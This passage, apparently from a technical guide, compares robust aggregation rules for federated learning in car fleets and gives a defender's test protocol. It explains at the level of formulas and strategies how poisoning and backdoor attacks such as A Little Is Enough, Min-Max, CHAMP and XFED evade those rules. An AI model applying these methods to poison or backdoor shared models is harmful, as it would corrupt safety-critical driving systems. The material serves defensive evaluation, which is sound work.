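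$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

If the previous result was 1.0 and the permitted distance τ is 0.25, the honest cars contribute differences of −0.1, 0, 0.15 and 0.2. The attacker's difference of 9 shrinks to 0.25. The five differences average 0.1, so the new result is 1.10. An attacker who sends −1.5 can only bring it down to 1.00.

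The method also has each client send momentum, a running average of its own recent gradients, instead of its latest gradient alone. Averaging reduces the randomness in honest updates, which makes it harder to hide a small malicious push in the same direction every round. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give such coordinated pushes as the reason for using history.

Momentum requires clients that return often. In the million-car fleet, a car's running average would describe a long-outdated model by the time the server selected it again. Centred clipping therefore suits a few data centres or a small trial better. It also needs the previous result to be free of poisoning, because the server measures each new update against it.

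### FLAME

FLAME combines a filter, a length limit and noise. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues introduced it in *FLAME* (2022). The server first groups the updates by the angle between them, using a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and keeps the majority group. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates and averages them. Finally, it adds noise to every parameter with standard deviation

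$$\sigma = \lambda \times \text{median length}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where ε and δ come from the theory of differential privacy and set the amount of noise.

The example has one parameter and all five updates are positive, so they point in the same direction and the filter keeps the attacker's update. Clipping to the median length of 1.15 gives 0.9, 1.0, 1.15, 1.15 and 1.15, which average 1.07 before noise is added.

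Noise that is tiny for any one parameter can add up to a large change across the whole model. *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (Mia and Amini, 2025) used ε = 3,000 and δ = 0.001, which makes λ about 0.0013. Across the 1.66 million parameters of the small image network mentioned earlier, the total length of this noise would be about 1.6 times that of the median update. Because the noise points in a random direction, it does far less damage than a deliberate change of the same length.

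FLAME adapts its length limit automatically and doesn't need a value for *f*. Its filter works best when honest updates point in similar directions and malicious ones do not. An operator should check that this holds on real fleet data before relying on the filter.

### Checking updates against data the server trusts

FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues introduced in *FLTrust* (2020), replaces the honest majority with a reference. The server keeps a small clean dataset and trains on it every round to produce its own update, $u_0$. Each car's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative:

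$$S_i = \max(0,\ \cos\theta_i)$$

An update at 60 degrees to the server's gets a score of 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more gets 0. The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes an average weighted by the scores. If the server's update in the example is 1.05, all five cars get a score of 1 and their updates all become 1.05, so the attacker gains nothing by sending 10. If the attacker sent −10, its update would get a score of 0 and the server would ignore it.

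*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen et al., 2025) objects that keeping clean data on the server contradicts the privacy purpose of federated learning, and *FAROS* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) considers the requirement hard to meet in practice. A carmaker can meet it more easily than most because it can use labelled recordings from its own test vehicles. Those recordings need to resemble the conditions the fleet encounters. If none of them contain snow, the server may give low scores to honest cars that drive in it.

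A server with clean data can also reject updates based on their loss. In the version from Fang, Cao and colleagues' *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020), the server builds the combined model with and without each update, then removes the updates that most increase the loss on its test set. As a simplified example, suppose the best change to the parameter is 1.1 and the loss is the squared distance from it. The honest updates have losses of 0.04 or less, while the attacker's is 79.21. Removing the attacker's update leaves a combined change of 1.0625.

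Other systems differ in what they measure and what they reject. Zeno compares losses on extra data, and FLShield combines accuracy on a validation set with the direction of the update (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *EnCAgg*). *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) builds on a system that divides the clients into pools. Each pool produces a candidate model, and the system keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a public validation set. The new version allows other measures because some attacks pass an accuracy check.

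Loss-based rejection can miss backdoors because the server's clean images contain no triggers. A backdoored update can also point largely in the same direction as the server's own update, since the attacker trained on clean images too. Loss-based rejection is better at catching faulty cars, mislabelled data and untargeted attacks.

Neither method needs a majority, which is a great advantage in small federations. In NVIDIA's federation of two training systems, a median or a distance comparison can't show which of two conflicting updates is wrong, but a trusted test set might.

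### How many attackers each rule tolerates, and what it costs to run

The limits below follow from the conditions that Zhang, Liu and colleagues list. The results are for the five-car example.

| Rule | Result | Attackers tolerated among 10 | Among 1,000 | Computing grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.85 | 0 | 0 | *dn* |
| Median | 1.15 | 4 | 499 | *dn* |
| Trimmed mean | 1.12 | 4 | 499 | *dn* log *n* |
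| Geometric median | 1.15 | 4 | 499 | *dn* × repetitions |
| Krum | 1.15 | 3 | 498 | *dn*² |
| Multi-Krum | 1.06 | 3 | 498 | *dn*² |
| Bulyan | 1.10 (seven cars) | 1 | 249 | *dn*² |
| Norm clipping | 1.15 | 4 | 499 | *dn* |
| Centred clipping | 1.10 | 4 | 499 | *dn* |
| FLAME | 1.07 before noise | 4 | 499 | *dn*² |
| FLTrust | 1.05 | No majority needed | No majority needed | *dn*, plus server training |

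Loss-based rejection isn't in their list. The amount of computation it needs depends on the size of the test set. Checking 1,000 updates on 10,000 images each takes 10 million image classifications per round.

The tolerated numbers of attackers are theoretical upper limits and aren't enough to show that a system is safe. The limit for the trimmed mean holds only if the operator trims enough. With norm clipping, the attackers' influence grows with their number, without a sudden failure when they make up half the vehicles in a round.

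Computing time hardly matters at the scale of most experiments. Dao and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds per aggregation for plain averaging, 0.33 for the median and 0.44 for Krum. Hu and colleagues used 20 clients per round and reported a total runtime of 25.32 seconds for plain averaging and 29.28 for Multi-Krum.

The difference would matter more for a fleet. Krum compares every pair of updates, so going from 1,000 cars per round to 5,000 multiplies the computation by 25. Memory may be the tighter constraint. A server can compute a plain average by adding up updates as they arrive, but to compute a median it needs all the values of a parameter together. With a 200-megabyte driving model and 1,000 cars, that means storing 200 gigabytes of updates.

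### What the mathematical guarantees cover

Many of these rules come with a theorem. In a typical one, the honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, their spread has a limit, and the attackers are fewer than some share of the round. The combined update then stays within a certain distance of the honest average:

$$\lVert \text{combined update} - \text{honest average} \rVert \le C$$

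In the example, the median differs from the honest average by 0.0875. If *C* is small enough, training converges near a solution that honest cars could have reached alone. For a neural network, that solution is usually a point where the honest cars' loss has levelled off, which may not be the best possible model.

The guarantee is useful against an attacker who wants to wreck the model, but it allows the combined update to move a parameter the wrong way. If the honest average is 0.1 and the permitted error is 0.2, the combined update could be −0.1. Zhang, Liu and colleagues note that most robust rules limit the distance from the honest average without ensuring that the combined update points in roughly the right direction. This matters more near convergence, when the honest average is small.

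The convergence guarantee does not rule out a backdoor. A backdoored model can do as well as a clean one on the honest cars' images, so both could lie near an honest solution.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that training under their own rule converges even when the filter mistakenly accepts some malicious updates, as long as those stay close enough to the honest ones. A patient backdoor attacker also sends small updates that are close to the honest ones.

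The assumption of similar honest data is also often false for cars.

CRFL, a method in the comparison by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, offers a certified guarantee against backdoor attacks up to a stated size. It clips and perturbs the shared model during training, then classifies each input by a vote among several noisy copies of the finished model. In the comparison, the average attack success rate on handwritten digits was 76.0% with CRFL and 76.7% with plain averaging. The attacks were presumably larger than the guarantee covers. An operator offered a certified defence should therefore ask how large an attack it covers, in the same units as the clipping limit.

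### Which rules held up in comparisons

Two comparisons from 2025 tested many rules without promoting one of their own. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran 17 defences against 15 attacks, with every client taking part in every round. In their experiments on CIFAR10 photographs, Dao and colleagues used 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, and selected 10 clients at random per round. The attacks began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds.

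These are the attack success rates, where lower is better:

| Rule | Zhang, Liu: digits, average of seven targeted attacks | Dao: photographs, fixed patch, 300 rounds | Dao: photographs, fixed patch, one enlarged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76.7% | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median | 42.4% | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 69.2% | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Geometric median | 62.5% | 81.0% | 23.3% |
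| Krum | 29.1% | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5% | 12.2% | – |
| Bulyan | 27.8% | – | – |
| Norm clipping | 75.6% | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Centred clipping | 74.1% | – | – |
| FLTrust | 18.8% | – | – |
| FLAME | 22.2% | 84.2% | – |

Norm clipping stopped the enlarged attack completely but did little against the gradual one, as expected from the arithmetic when attackers send about a tenth of the updates. The trimmed mean showed the same pattern. Krum worked well against the gradual attack but poorly against the enlarged one. In the enlarged attack, all the malicious clients took part in a single round, and their updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum tended to select a malicious one.

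Using the trimmed mean or geometric median instead of plain averaging appears to have made the gradual attack stronger. The server's step size may explain part of the increase.

Dao and colleagues found that a backdoor builds up more slowly and lasts longer when the server uses a small step size, applying only a small part of each average. Their results for plain averaging show the same pattern, with the backdoor lasting 263 rounds after the gradual attack ended, compared with 20 under the trimmed mean. If the two runs used different step sizes, the difference in success rates can't be attributed to the rule alone.

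The two comparisons disagree sharply about FLAME. Dao and colleagues found that only 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious, so it was removing mainly honest clients' updates. If it had rejected updates at random, about 15% would have been malicious. Zhang, Liu and colleagues rank FLAME among the best defences. The two studies used different data, attacks and participation, so an operator can't assume that either result carries over to a fleet.

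Multi-Krum's figure of 12.2% also makes it look better than it would in practice, because Dao and colleagues told the server how many updates in each round were malicious, which a real operator would not know.

Triggers that the attacker optimizes defeated nearly every rule. Dao and colleagues tested one such method, IBA, on photographs, and it succeeded 100% of the time under plain averaging and six of the seven robust rules. Under the seventh, Robust Learning Rate, which reverses the server's step for parameters where too few clients agree on the direction, IBA still succeeded 60.8% of the time. However, IBA's trigger fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, so part of that success isn't due to a backdoor.

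The ranking changes for untargeted attacks. On digits, Zhang, Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy under attack of 92.0% for FLTrust, 72.5% for the median, 62.4% for plain averaging and 58.4% for Krum. Krum was therefore worse than plain averaging, which has no defence.

Papers that propose a new rule give weaker evidence about the old ones, but they broadly agree that Krum and its variants help against some backdoors. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) found that, with 40% of clients malicious, only Krum and its own rule greatly reduced backdoor success while keeping accuracy high. Hu and colleagues found that Multi-Krum cut the success rate of model replacement on photographs from 65.2% to 2.9%, but cut that of an attack that used rare images and stayed close to the shared model only from 63.7% to 56.7%.

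### What the rules cost in clean accuracy

A rule that discards or distorts honest updates makes the model worse in every round, including the many rounds without an attacker. These are the percentage points of accuracy lost relative to plain averaging when nobody attacks:

| Rule | Dao and colleagues | Zhang, Yang and colleagues (CIFAR10) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1.5 | – |
| FLTrust | – | 1.5 |
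| FLAME | 2.2 | – |
| Multi-Krum | 2.3 | – |
| Trimmed mean | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Geometric median | 5.9 | – |
| Krum | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Median | 20.7 | 19.9 |

The two sources report similarly large performance losses from using the median, which did no better than plain averaging against the gradual backdoor. Robust Learning Rate reduced performance by 46.9 points, so few people would want to use the resulting model despite its good security results.

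Tests on easy tasks understate these losses. The median lost only 2.3 points on handwritten digits in tests by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, and 0.6 points on the traffic-light images that Mia and Amini used. An operator should measure the loss on the hardest driving task the model has to perform, and measure it separately for rare signs and conditions, because a robust rule is most likely to discard updates that reflect them.

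Adding noise can also reduce accuracy. Hu and colleagues tested clipping with noise against three backdoor attacks on photographs. Accuracy was 3.9 to 16.1 points lower than with plain averaging under the same attack, and the attacks still succeeded 16% to 25% of the time. On handwritten digits, the noise reduced accuracy by almost nothing, but one attack still succeeded 85% of the time. The paper's text and tables disagree on several figures, so small differences between rules are weak evidence that one is better.

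For a large fleet, clipping with equal weights is the most defensible starting point. It reduces accuracy only slightly and stops one car from replacing the model in a single round, and a gradual attack is slow when few of the cars are compromised. A carmaker with representative labelled recordings can also compare the cars' updates with one it computes from those recordings. In a small trial, where the same few attackers can take part in most rounds, Multi-Krum is worth testing alongside clipping, with *f* set to the largest number of attackers the operator expects in any round.

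## Testing the rule against attacks designed to pass it

An aggregation rule that stops a careless attacker may do little against one who knows how it works. Most rules screen for updates that differ sharply from the others, so an attacker can evade them by sending updates that differ only about as much as those from honest cars. Researchers have used this method against the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and clipping, and defenders should expect real attackers to use it too.

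### The room inside the normal spread

The honest cars in the five-car example sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.2. Suppose the attacker wants to hold the parameter down and sends 0.85 instead of 10:

| Rule | Result if the attacker sends 10 | Result if the attacker sends 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.85 | 1.02 |
| Norm clipping (limit 1.5) | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Median | 1.15 | 1.00 |
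| Multi-Krum (keeps four) | 1.06 | 0.975 |
| Krum | 1.15 | 0.90 |

The trimmed mean drops the attacker's 0.85 but also the highest value, which came from an honest car. Krum now selects 0.9 because the attacker's update is close to it, which lowers the score of 0.9 from 0.0725 to 0.0125. Multi-Krum keeps the attacker's update and discards the honest 1.2. None of these rules does better than plain averaging here, and three do worse.

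The attacker's update does not stand out, because it is 0.05 from the nearest honest update, the same as the gap between the updates at 1.15 and 1.2. It does little damage in one round, but an attacker can shift many parameters at once and repeat the attack in later rounds.

### "A Little Is Enough"

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) worked out how far a malicious update can be from the honest mean and still pass. The compromised clients first train honestly and pool their results. For each parameter, they calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, a measure of spread. They then all send μ + *z*σ, where *z* is the number of standard deviations from the mean. In the example, 0.85 is about 1.5 standard deviations below the honest mean.

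To control a rule based on the median, the attackers' value has to become the median, so some honest clients must lie even further out than they do. With *n* clients and *m* attackers, the number of honest clients they need is

$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - m$$

If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the attackers can use the largest *z* for which

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n}$$

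where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above the mean. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, *s* is 2, the right-hand side is 0.96 and *z* is about 1.75.

The attackers don't have to know the rule or see any honest update, but they need enough compromised clients to estimate how much honest updates vary. The attack also assumes that all clients draw similar data. These conditions fit a small trial better than a national fleet, where a compromised car will usually be the only one in its round.

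The experiments used 51 clients. With 20% of them malicious and *z* set to 1, accuracy on CIFAR10 photographs fell by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. These must be relative falls, since the model was only 59.6% accurate without the attack. The paper's formula allows ten attackers among 51 a shift of only about half a standard deviation, so the attack worked well beyond the range the theory covers.

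The backdoor version is gentler. The attackers train on triggered images with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, then cut off whatever still falls outside it. With 12 attackers among 51 and *z* at just 0.2, a white square in the corner of a photograph produced these results:

| Rule | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.7% | 55.6% |
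| Bulyan | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 95.1% | 52.5% |

Going back to plain averaging would not help for long. When Baruch and colleagues raised *z* to 1 in tests on handwritten digits and gave the backdoor more weight in training, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time under plain averaging.

### Attacks optimized against one rule

Fang and colleagues, who also proposed the loss-based rejection described earlier, designed untargeted attacks around particular rules. In each round the attacker works out which way every parameter would move without an attack, then tries to push the combined model as far as possible the other way. If *w* is the model the server would have produced, *w*′ the one it produces under attack, and *s* a list of +1s and −1s giving the undisturbed directions, the attacker maximizes

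$$s^{T}(w - w')$$

Attackers do best against the trimmed mean and median by sending a value just beyond the most extreme honest value on the wrong side, as 0.85 was. Against Krum, they send nearly identical updates so that these count as each other's close neighbours. They start with a very large push and halve it until Krum would select one of their updates.

The paper tests an attacker who sees every client's update, as an upper bound on the threat, and one who sees only the compromised clients' updates and estimates the rest. There were 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, and all took part in every round. These are the error rates of a neural network on handwritten digits:

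| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Attacker sees only its own clients | Attacker sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Krum would have appeared completely robust if tested only against label flipping, but an attack designed to pass the rule succeeded. The attacker hardly needed to see the honest updates to break Krum, although seeing them helped against the trimmed mean.

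The results are consistent with the theorems about these rules. The proofs for the median and trimmed mean show how the error shrinks as clients gain data, but they leave out constant factors, so two rules can have the same guarantee even if one makes errors a hundred times larger.

For their main attacks, Fang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the aggregation rule, which a company might publish to build trust. Attacks designed for one rule also worked against others, to varying degrees. Loss-based rejection stopped the attacks designed for the trimmed mean but not those designed for Krum.

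### Attacks that only limit their distance

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021) introduced two attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, that can work without knowledge of the rule. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, set out their definitions. The attacker starts from the average honest update and adds a push of size γ in a harmful direction. Min-Max uses the largest γ for which the malicious update $g_m$ is no further from any honest update than two honest updates are from each other:

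$$\max_{i}\lVert g_m - g_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j}\lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

Min-Sum instead limits the sum of squared distances from the malicious update to the honest updates. That sum may not exceed the largest such sum from any one honest update to the others.

In the five-car example, both attacks would send 0.9, the same as the lowest honest car, but they can move much further from the average when the model has many parameters. Suppose honest updates vary independently around their average with standard deviation σ in each of *d* parameters. Two honest updates are then about σ√(2*d*) apart, and Min-Max can push about σ√*d* away from the average. For the small image network with 1.66 million parameters, that is about 1,290 times σ. Each honest update is just as far from the average, but in a random direction, so honest deviations largely cancel while the attackers' pushes add up.

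*FedReview* (2024) found both attacks ineffective in practical federated learning, even when the server had no defence, because the permitted push was too small to outweigh the progress made by honest clients. It attributes earlier successes to tests that used single gradients or very short local training. But in *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) measured a loss of 17.7 percentage points from Min-Max on handwritten digits under plain averaging, with 20% of clients malicious. The attack's success evidently depends on the training settings, so a low success rate against a new defence could mean that the attack would have failed in that simulation even without the defence.

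### Pushing the same way in every round

Baruch and colleagues pointed out that the defences of their time evaluated each round separately. A rule that keeps no record of earlier rounds can't detect that an attacker has pushed the model slightly in the same direction a hundred times.

If an attacker moves a parameter by 0.05 per round in a random direction, the pushes partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.5 after 100 rounds. If the direction stays the same, they add up to 5. Honest training would correct some of this, but it would correct less of a backdoor, which causes less error on honest vehicles' data.

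Xie, Fang and Gong used this principle to build PoisonedFL, an attack they describe in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025). Its fake clients send updates in the same direction throughout training. In tests on CIFAR10 by Mouri and colleagues, where 20% of clients were fake, PoisonedFL reduced accuracy by 50.9 points under the trimmed mean, 38.2 under the median, 8.9 under FLAME and 3.5 under Multi-Krum. Mouri and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, so their figures may understate PoisonedFL's effect.

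Centred clipping with momentum was an early response to small repeated pushes, but it needs clients that return often.

### Does clipping stop backdoors?

The longest-running argument concerns norm clipping, the cheapest defence for a large fleet.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* on digits written by 3,383 people, with each writer as one client. The server selected 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike in earlier studies, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of those same 7s.

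The attacker knew the clipping limit and trained within it. With one attacker in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of clients, a limit of 3 largely stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. About 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit rarely changed them. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little random noise weakened the attack further. Without any defence, the backdoor was less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were compromised.

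Sun and colleagues gave no method for choosing the limit or the noise, and said that an attacker might find a better update within the same limit.

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded by changing the inputs. They targeted "edge cases", rare but genuine images that a model would normally classify correctly. For example, they labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and 7s from an unusual handwriting collection as 1s. Formally, an edge case is an input whose probability is below some small number *p* but above zero, because a server can more easily detect inputs with zero probability.

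Few honest clients hold such images, so few send updates that correct the mistake. For connected vehicles, an equivalent might be an old stop sign design still used in a few towns.

Wang and colleagues planted these backdoors in three ways. In the first, the attacker only changes the training data. In the second, the attacker also pulls the model back during training whenever it moves more than a set distance from the shared model, which keeps the update under a clipping limit. In the third, the attacker also enlarges the update as much as the limit allows. The researchers report success with 0.5% to 1% of clients compromised and say that the attacks withstand clipping, added noise, Krum and Multi-Krum, though they do not claim that the attacks beat every defence.

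The paper also gives a theoretical reason to doubt clipping. If someone can fool a model by changing an input slightly, then under mild conditions a correspondingly small change to the model's parameters can plant a backdoor. A clipping limit that allows honest updates may therefore also allow the attacker's. Another result in the paper is that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently for every possible network. This is a worst-case result, so a tester may still find a particular backdoor.

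The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Sun and colleagues showed that clipping works when honest clients have examples that contradict the backdoor, and Wang and colleagues showed that it can fail when hardly any of them do. Later results broadly support this. In the comparisons described earlier, Multi-Krum barely reduced the success of an attack using rare images, and some backdoors on unusual inputs faded too slowly to measure.

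The number of attackers remains unsettled. In a fleet of a million, 0.5% to 1% is 5,000 to 10,000 cars. That is at least 50 times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning, and five to ten times their maximum for data poisoning. With clipping, each update has little influence in a large round, and neither paper tested rounds of 1,000 clients with an attacker in only one round out of ten. A carmaker therefore can't rely on either paper and has to test rare inputs at its own round size.

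### An attacker that learns from the server

Earlier attacks that hide from a rule usually require the attacker to know the rule or guess how much hiding is enough. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, let the attacker find out by observing the shared model. Their attack, CHAMP, uses the loss

$$L_t = L_{\text{pois}} + \alpha_t\, L_{\text{prox}}$$

where $L_{\text{pois}}$ teaches the backdoor and $L_{\text{prox}}$ keeps the client's model close to the shared one. The weight $\alpha_t$ changes from round to round. When the client receives the next shared model, it estimates whether its last update got in. If it seems to have been rejected, the client raises $\alpha_t$ and hides more. If it got in, the client poisons more strongly.

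To make that estimate, the client trains six small reference models, three with the backdoor and three without. It then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs on triggered images, and applies the classifier to the shared model. This can reveal traces of a backdoor before the model starts giving the attacker's answer.

The tests had ten clients, one of them malicious, and all took part in every round. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR10:

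| Rule | Ordinary data poisoning | CHAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50.6% | – |
| Geometric median | 43.4% | 45.7% |
| Median | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| Bulyan | 0.8% | 82.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| Krum | 3.1% | 100% |
| Robust Learning Rate | 26.2% | 97.4% |

The rules that performed best against the ordinary attack were among the worst against the adaptive one. Krum and similar rules select whole updates, so a malicious update that is selected has more influence than it would in a plain average.

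McGaughey and colleagues chose among three ways of measuring closeness for each rule. A real attacker who didn't know the rule couldn't do this. The choice matters a great deal, since Krum held the attack to 2.5% when the attacker measured closeness by angle. However, an attacker who used one of the other measures against every rule would still have achieved the figures above for Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, and 75.1% for Robust Learning Rate.

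The feedback would be much poorer in a large fleet. In the million-car fleet, an attacker with 100 cars would see a new shared model only about once in ten rounds, after thousands of other updates had changed it. CHAMP is a serious concern for a small trial or a few data centres, where the same client returns every round.

### Attackers that never communicate

Many attacks also assume that compromised clients exchange data and coordinate what they send. Across many cars, this would create traffic that a carmaker might notice. Mouri and colleagues designed XFED as an attack in which the malware on each device works alone.

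Each compromised client computes an honest update, then adds a vector pointing in the opposite direction. It estimates how large this vector can be and still pass the rule from how far the shared model moved between past rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median of those movements and adds four times their typical deviation from that median. The norm of the resulting vector sets the size of the one it adds to the update. The client doesn't need to know the rule or see other clients' updates.

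XFED aims to reduce accuracy and does not plant a backdoor. With 20% of clients malicious, it caused these losses on handwritten digits, from a starting accuracy of 93% to 95%:

| Rule | Min-Max, with coordination | XFED, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 17.7 points | 81.4 points |
| Median | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| FLAME | 34.1 | 79.2 |
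| FLTrust | 8.3 | 7.4 |

XFED was only slightly stronger than Min-Max against the three older robust rules. It was much stronger against FLAME and some other recent defences, several of which it broke with just 5% of clients.

Mouri and colleagues also simulated 50,000 clients with 500 selected at random per round, which is closer to a real fleet than most experiments are. They report that XFED again did better than other attacks in almost all cases. But at the default share of 20%, the attacker controls 10,000 clients, equivalent to 200,000 cars in a fleet of a million. A shared software flaw might give an attacker that many. Mouri and colleagues disagree with Shejwalkar and colleagues that plain averaging is enough in practice, but their results with 5% or 20% of clients compromised can't refute that claim, which concerns a share of 0.01%.

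XFED also needs a history of shared models. A car that the server selects once in 1,000 rounds would have very little of it.

### How defences have responded

One defence, FLTrust, gives the server a small clean dataset to check updates against. Mouri and colleagues found it the most consistent defence, even with 30% of clients malicious, and recommend it to anyone who can collect such a dataset. The dataset has to be balanced. When they made its mix of classes more lopsided, accuracy on shopping records fell from 73.9% to 61.9%. Liu and colleagues report that BadSampler, an attack that trains on a harmful selection of correctly labelled images, reduced FLTrust's accuracy by 8.98%.

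EnCAgg, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, uses trusted clients instead of trusted data. It requires at least two clients known to be honest. The server reduces every update to two numbers that capture as much of the variation between updates as possible, then groups updates that lie close together. The distance between the known honest clients determines how close updates must be to be grouped. A second step tries to recover honest updates left outside the main group. The method is designed for attackers who behave well in some rounds and attack in others, which would defeat a rule that assumes a fixed number of attackers.

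A carmaker could use its own test cars as the trusted clients. EnCAgg's weak point is probably its reduction of each update to two numbers, because an attacker could push in a direction where updates vary little, which would barely change the two numbers. A test of EnCAgg for a fleet should include that attack.

Another option is to combine a filter with clean retraining, as Fenaux and colleagues did with partial success.

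### A test protocol

A defender can turn these findings into a test that takes a few simulated training runs per attack:

1. **Set the attacker's share from the fleet.** Use the 0.01% and 0.1% ceilings for ordinary attackers, and something like 5% for a flaw shared by a whole model line. A small federation should test one compromised client, however large a share that is.

2. **Select clients at random.** If the simulation is too small to contain even one compromised client at that share, give each place in a round to an attacker with the required probability. Keep the real round size if possible. Record how many malicious updates the server received.

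3. **Tell the attacker the rule.** Give it the clipping limit, the filter's threshold and the kind of trusted data, then let it train with a penalty based on the server's own check. Tune that penalty separately for each defence. Include attacks that use small repeated pushes and, for a small federation, feedback from the shared model.

4. **Vary the trigger and the honest data.** Test a patch, a feature of the scene and a rare genuine input. Run each with no honest client holding a correct example, and again with a few who do. This one setting accounts for much of the disagreement over clipping.

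5. **Repeat with different random seeds.** A seed fixes the random choices in a run, including which clients the server selects. With 50 clients per round, 500 rounds and a 0.01% share, about one run in twelve contains no malicious update at all. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, five runs will miss it about a third of the time, and it takes 14 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Use the same seeds for every defence, and report the worst run as well as the average.

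6. **Keep training after the attacker stops.** Measure the attack success rate in every honest round until at least the next planned release, since a backdoor can dip and come back.

The defender should decide what counts as a pass before running these tests. It is sensible to compare the attack success rate with an unpoisoned model's error on the same triggered images, and to set a maximum loss of clean accuracy for each class of sign.

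### Mistakes that flatter a defence

The most common mistake is to reuse old attacks without adapting them to the rule being tested. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, published in September 2026, tests its defence against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, with *z* set at 1.5, and against Min-Max and Min-Sum. These are reasonable benchmarks, but they were designed for other rules. The paper also concentrates on untargeted model poisoning, on the grounds that targeted attacks are easier to detect. Sun and colleagues argued that untargeted attacks are easier to detect, because they lower overall accuracy and a backdoor need not. Whichever view is right, passing a test against untargeted attacks is little evidence that a defence stops backdoors.

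Testers can also mistakenly credit a defence for stopping an attack that never worked. Running each attack first on plain averaging and on a rule it was built to pass helps prevent this. Plain averaging alone isn't enough, since the gentle backdoor from *A Little Is Enough* succeeded only 7.3% of the time under plain averaging but 95.1% under Krum.

A real server also wouldn't know the exact number of attackers. Fang and colleagues gave their server this number to show that the attacks worked even under conditions that favoured the defence. Doing the same when promoting a defence makes the rule look better than it would be in use. The operator should set the server's assumed number once, from the fleet estimate, and keep it fixed when the number of simulated attackers changes.

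Giving every client identical data can also help a defence. Honest updates then vary less, so malicious ones stand out more and the rule discards less of the useful information. Splitting recordings among clients by region and weather gives a fairer test.

Averaging success rates across attacks can hide a defence's most important failure. If five attacks each succeed 2% of the time and a sixth succeeds 90% of the time, the average is about 17%, but an attacker who knows the rule will use the sixth.

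## Handling vehicles with unusual data and updates the server cannot read

A rule that discards outliers may discard updates from honest cars that drive in unusual conditions, including the only cars that have driven on ice. Secure aggregation hides each car's update from the server, so the server can't identify outliers.

### Why an honest car can look malicious

A car in a snowy region records white road edges and half-buried signs, and training on those images changes parameters that a car in a hot, dry city may hardly affect. A different camera or mounting height alters every image, so two car models can send different updates after driving down the same street. When the driver supplies the label, one who cuts corners teaches the network different steering angles. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (Wan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) warns that detection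 methods work less well when differences in data are hard to tell from signs of an attack.

Suppose nine cars train a parameter that helps the network recognize ice. Six drive on dry roads and send −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.10. The other three drive in snow and send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The plain average is 0.33, but the median is only 0.05, and it would still be 0.05 if the snow cars each sent 100. A trimmed mean that drops three values from each end also gives 0.05, and Krum, configured for three attackers, selects 0. With any of these three rules, the model stays bad at recognizing ice, so the snow cars send similar updates in the next round and the server ignores them again. Norm clipping with a limit of 1.5 would leave all nine updates unchanged, so the average would still be 0.33.

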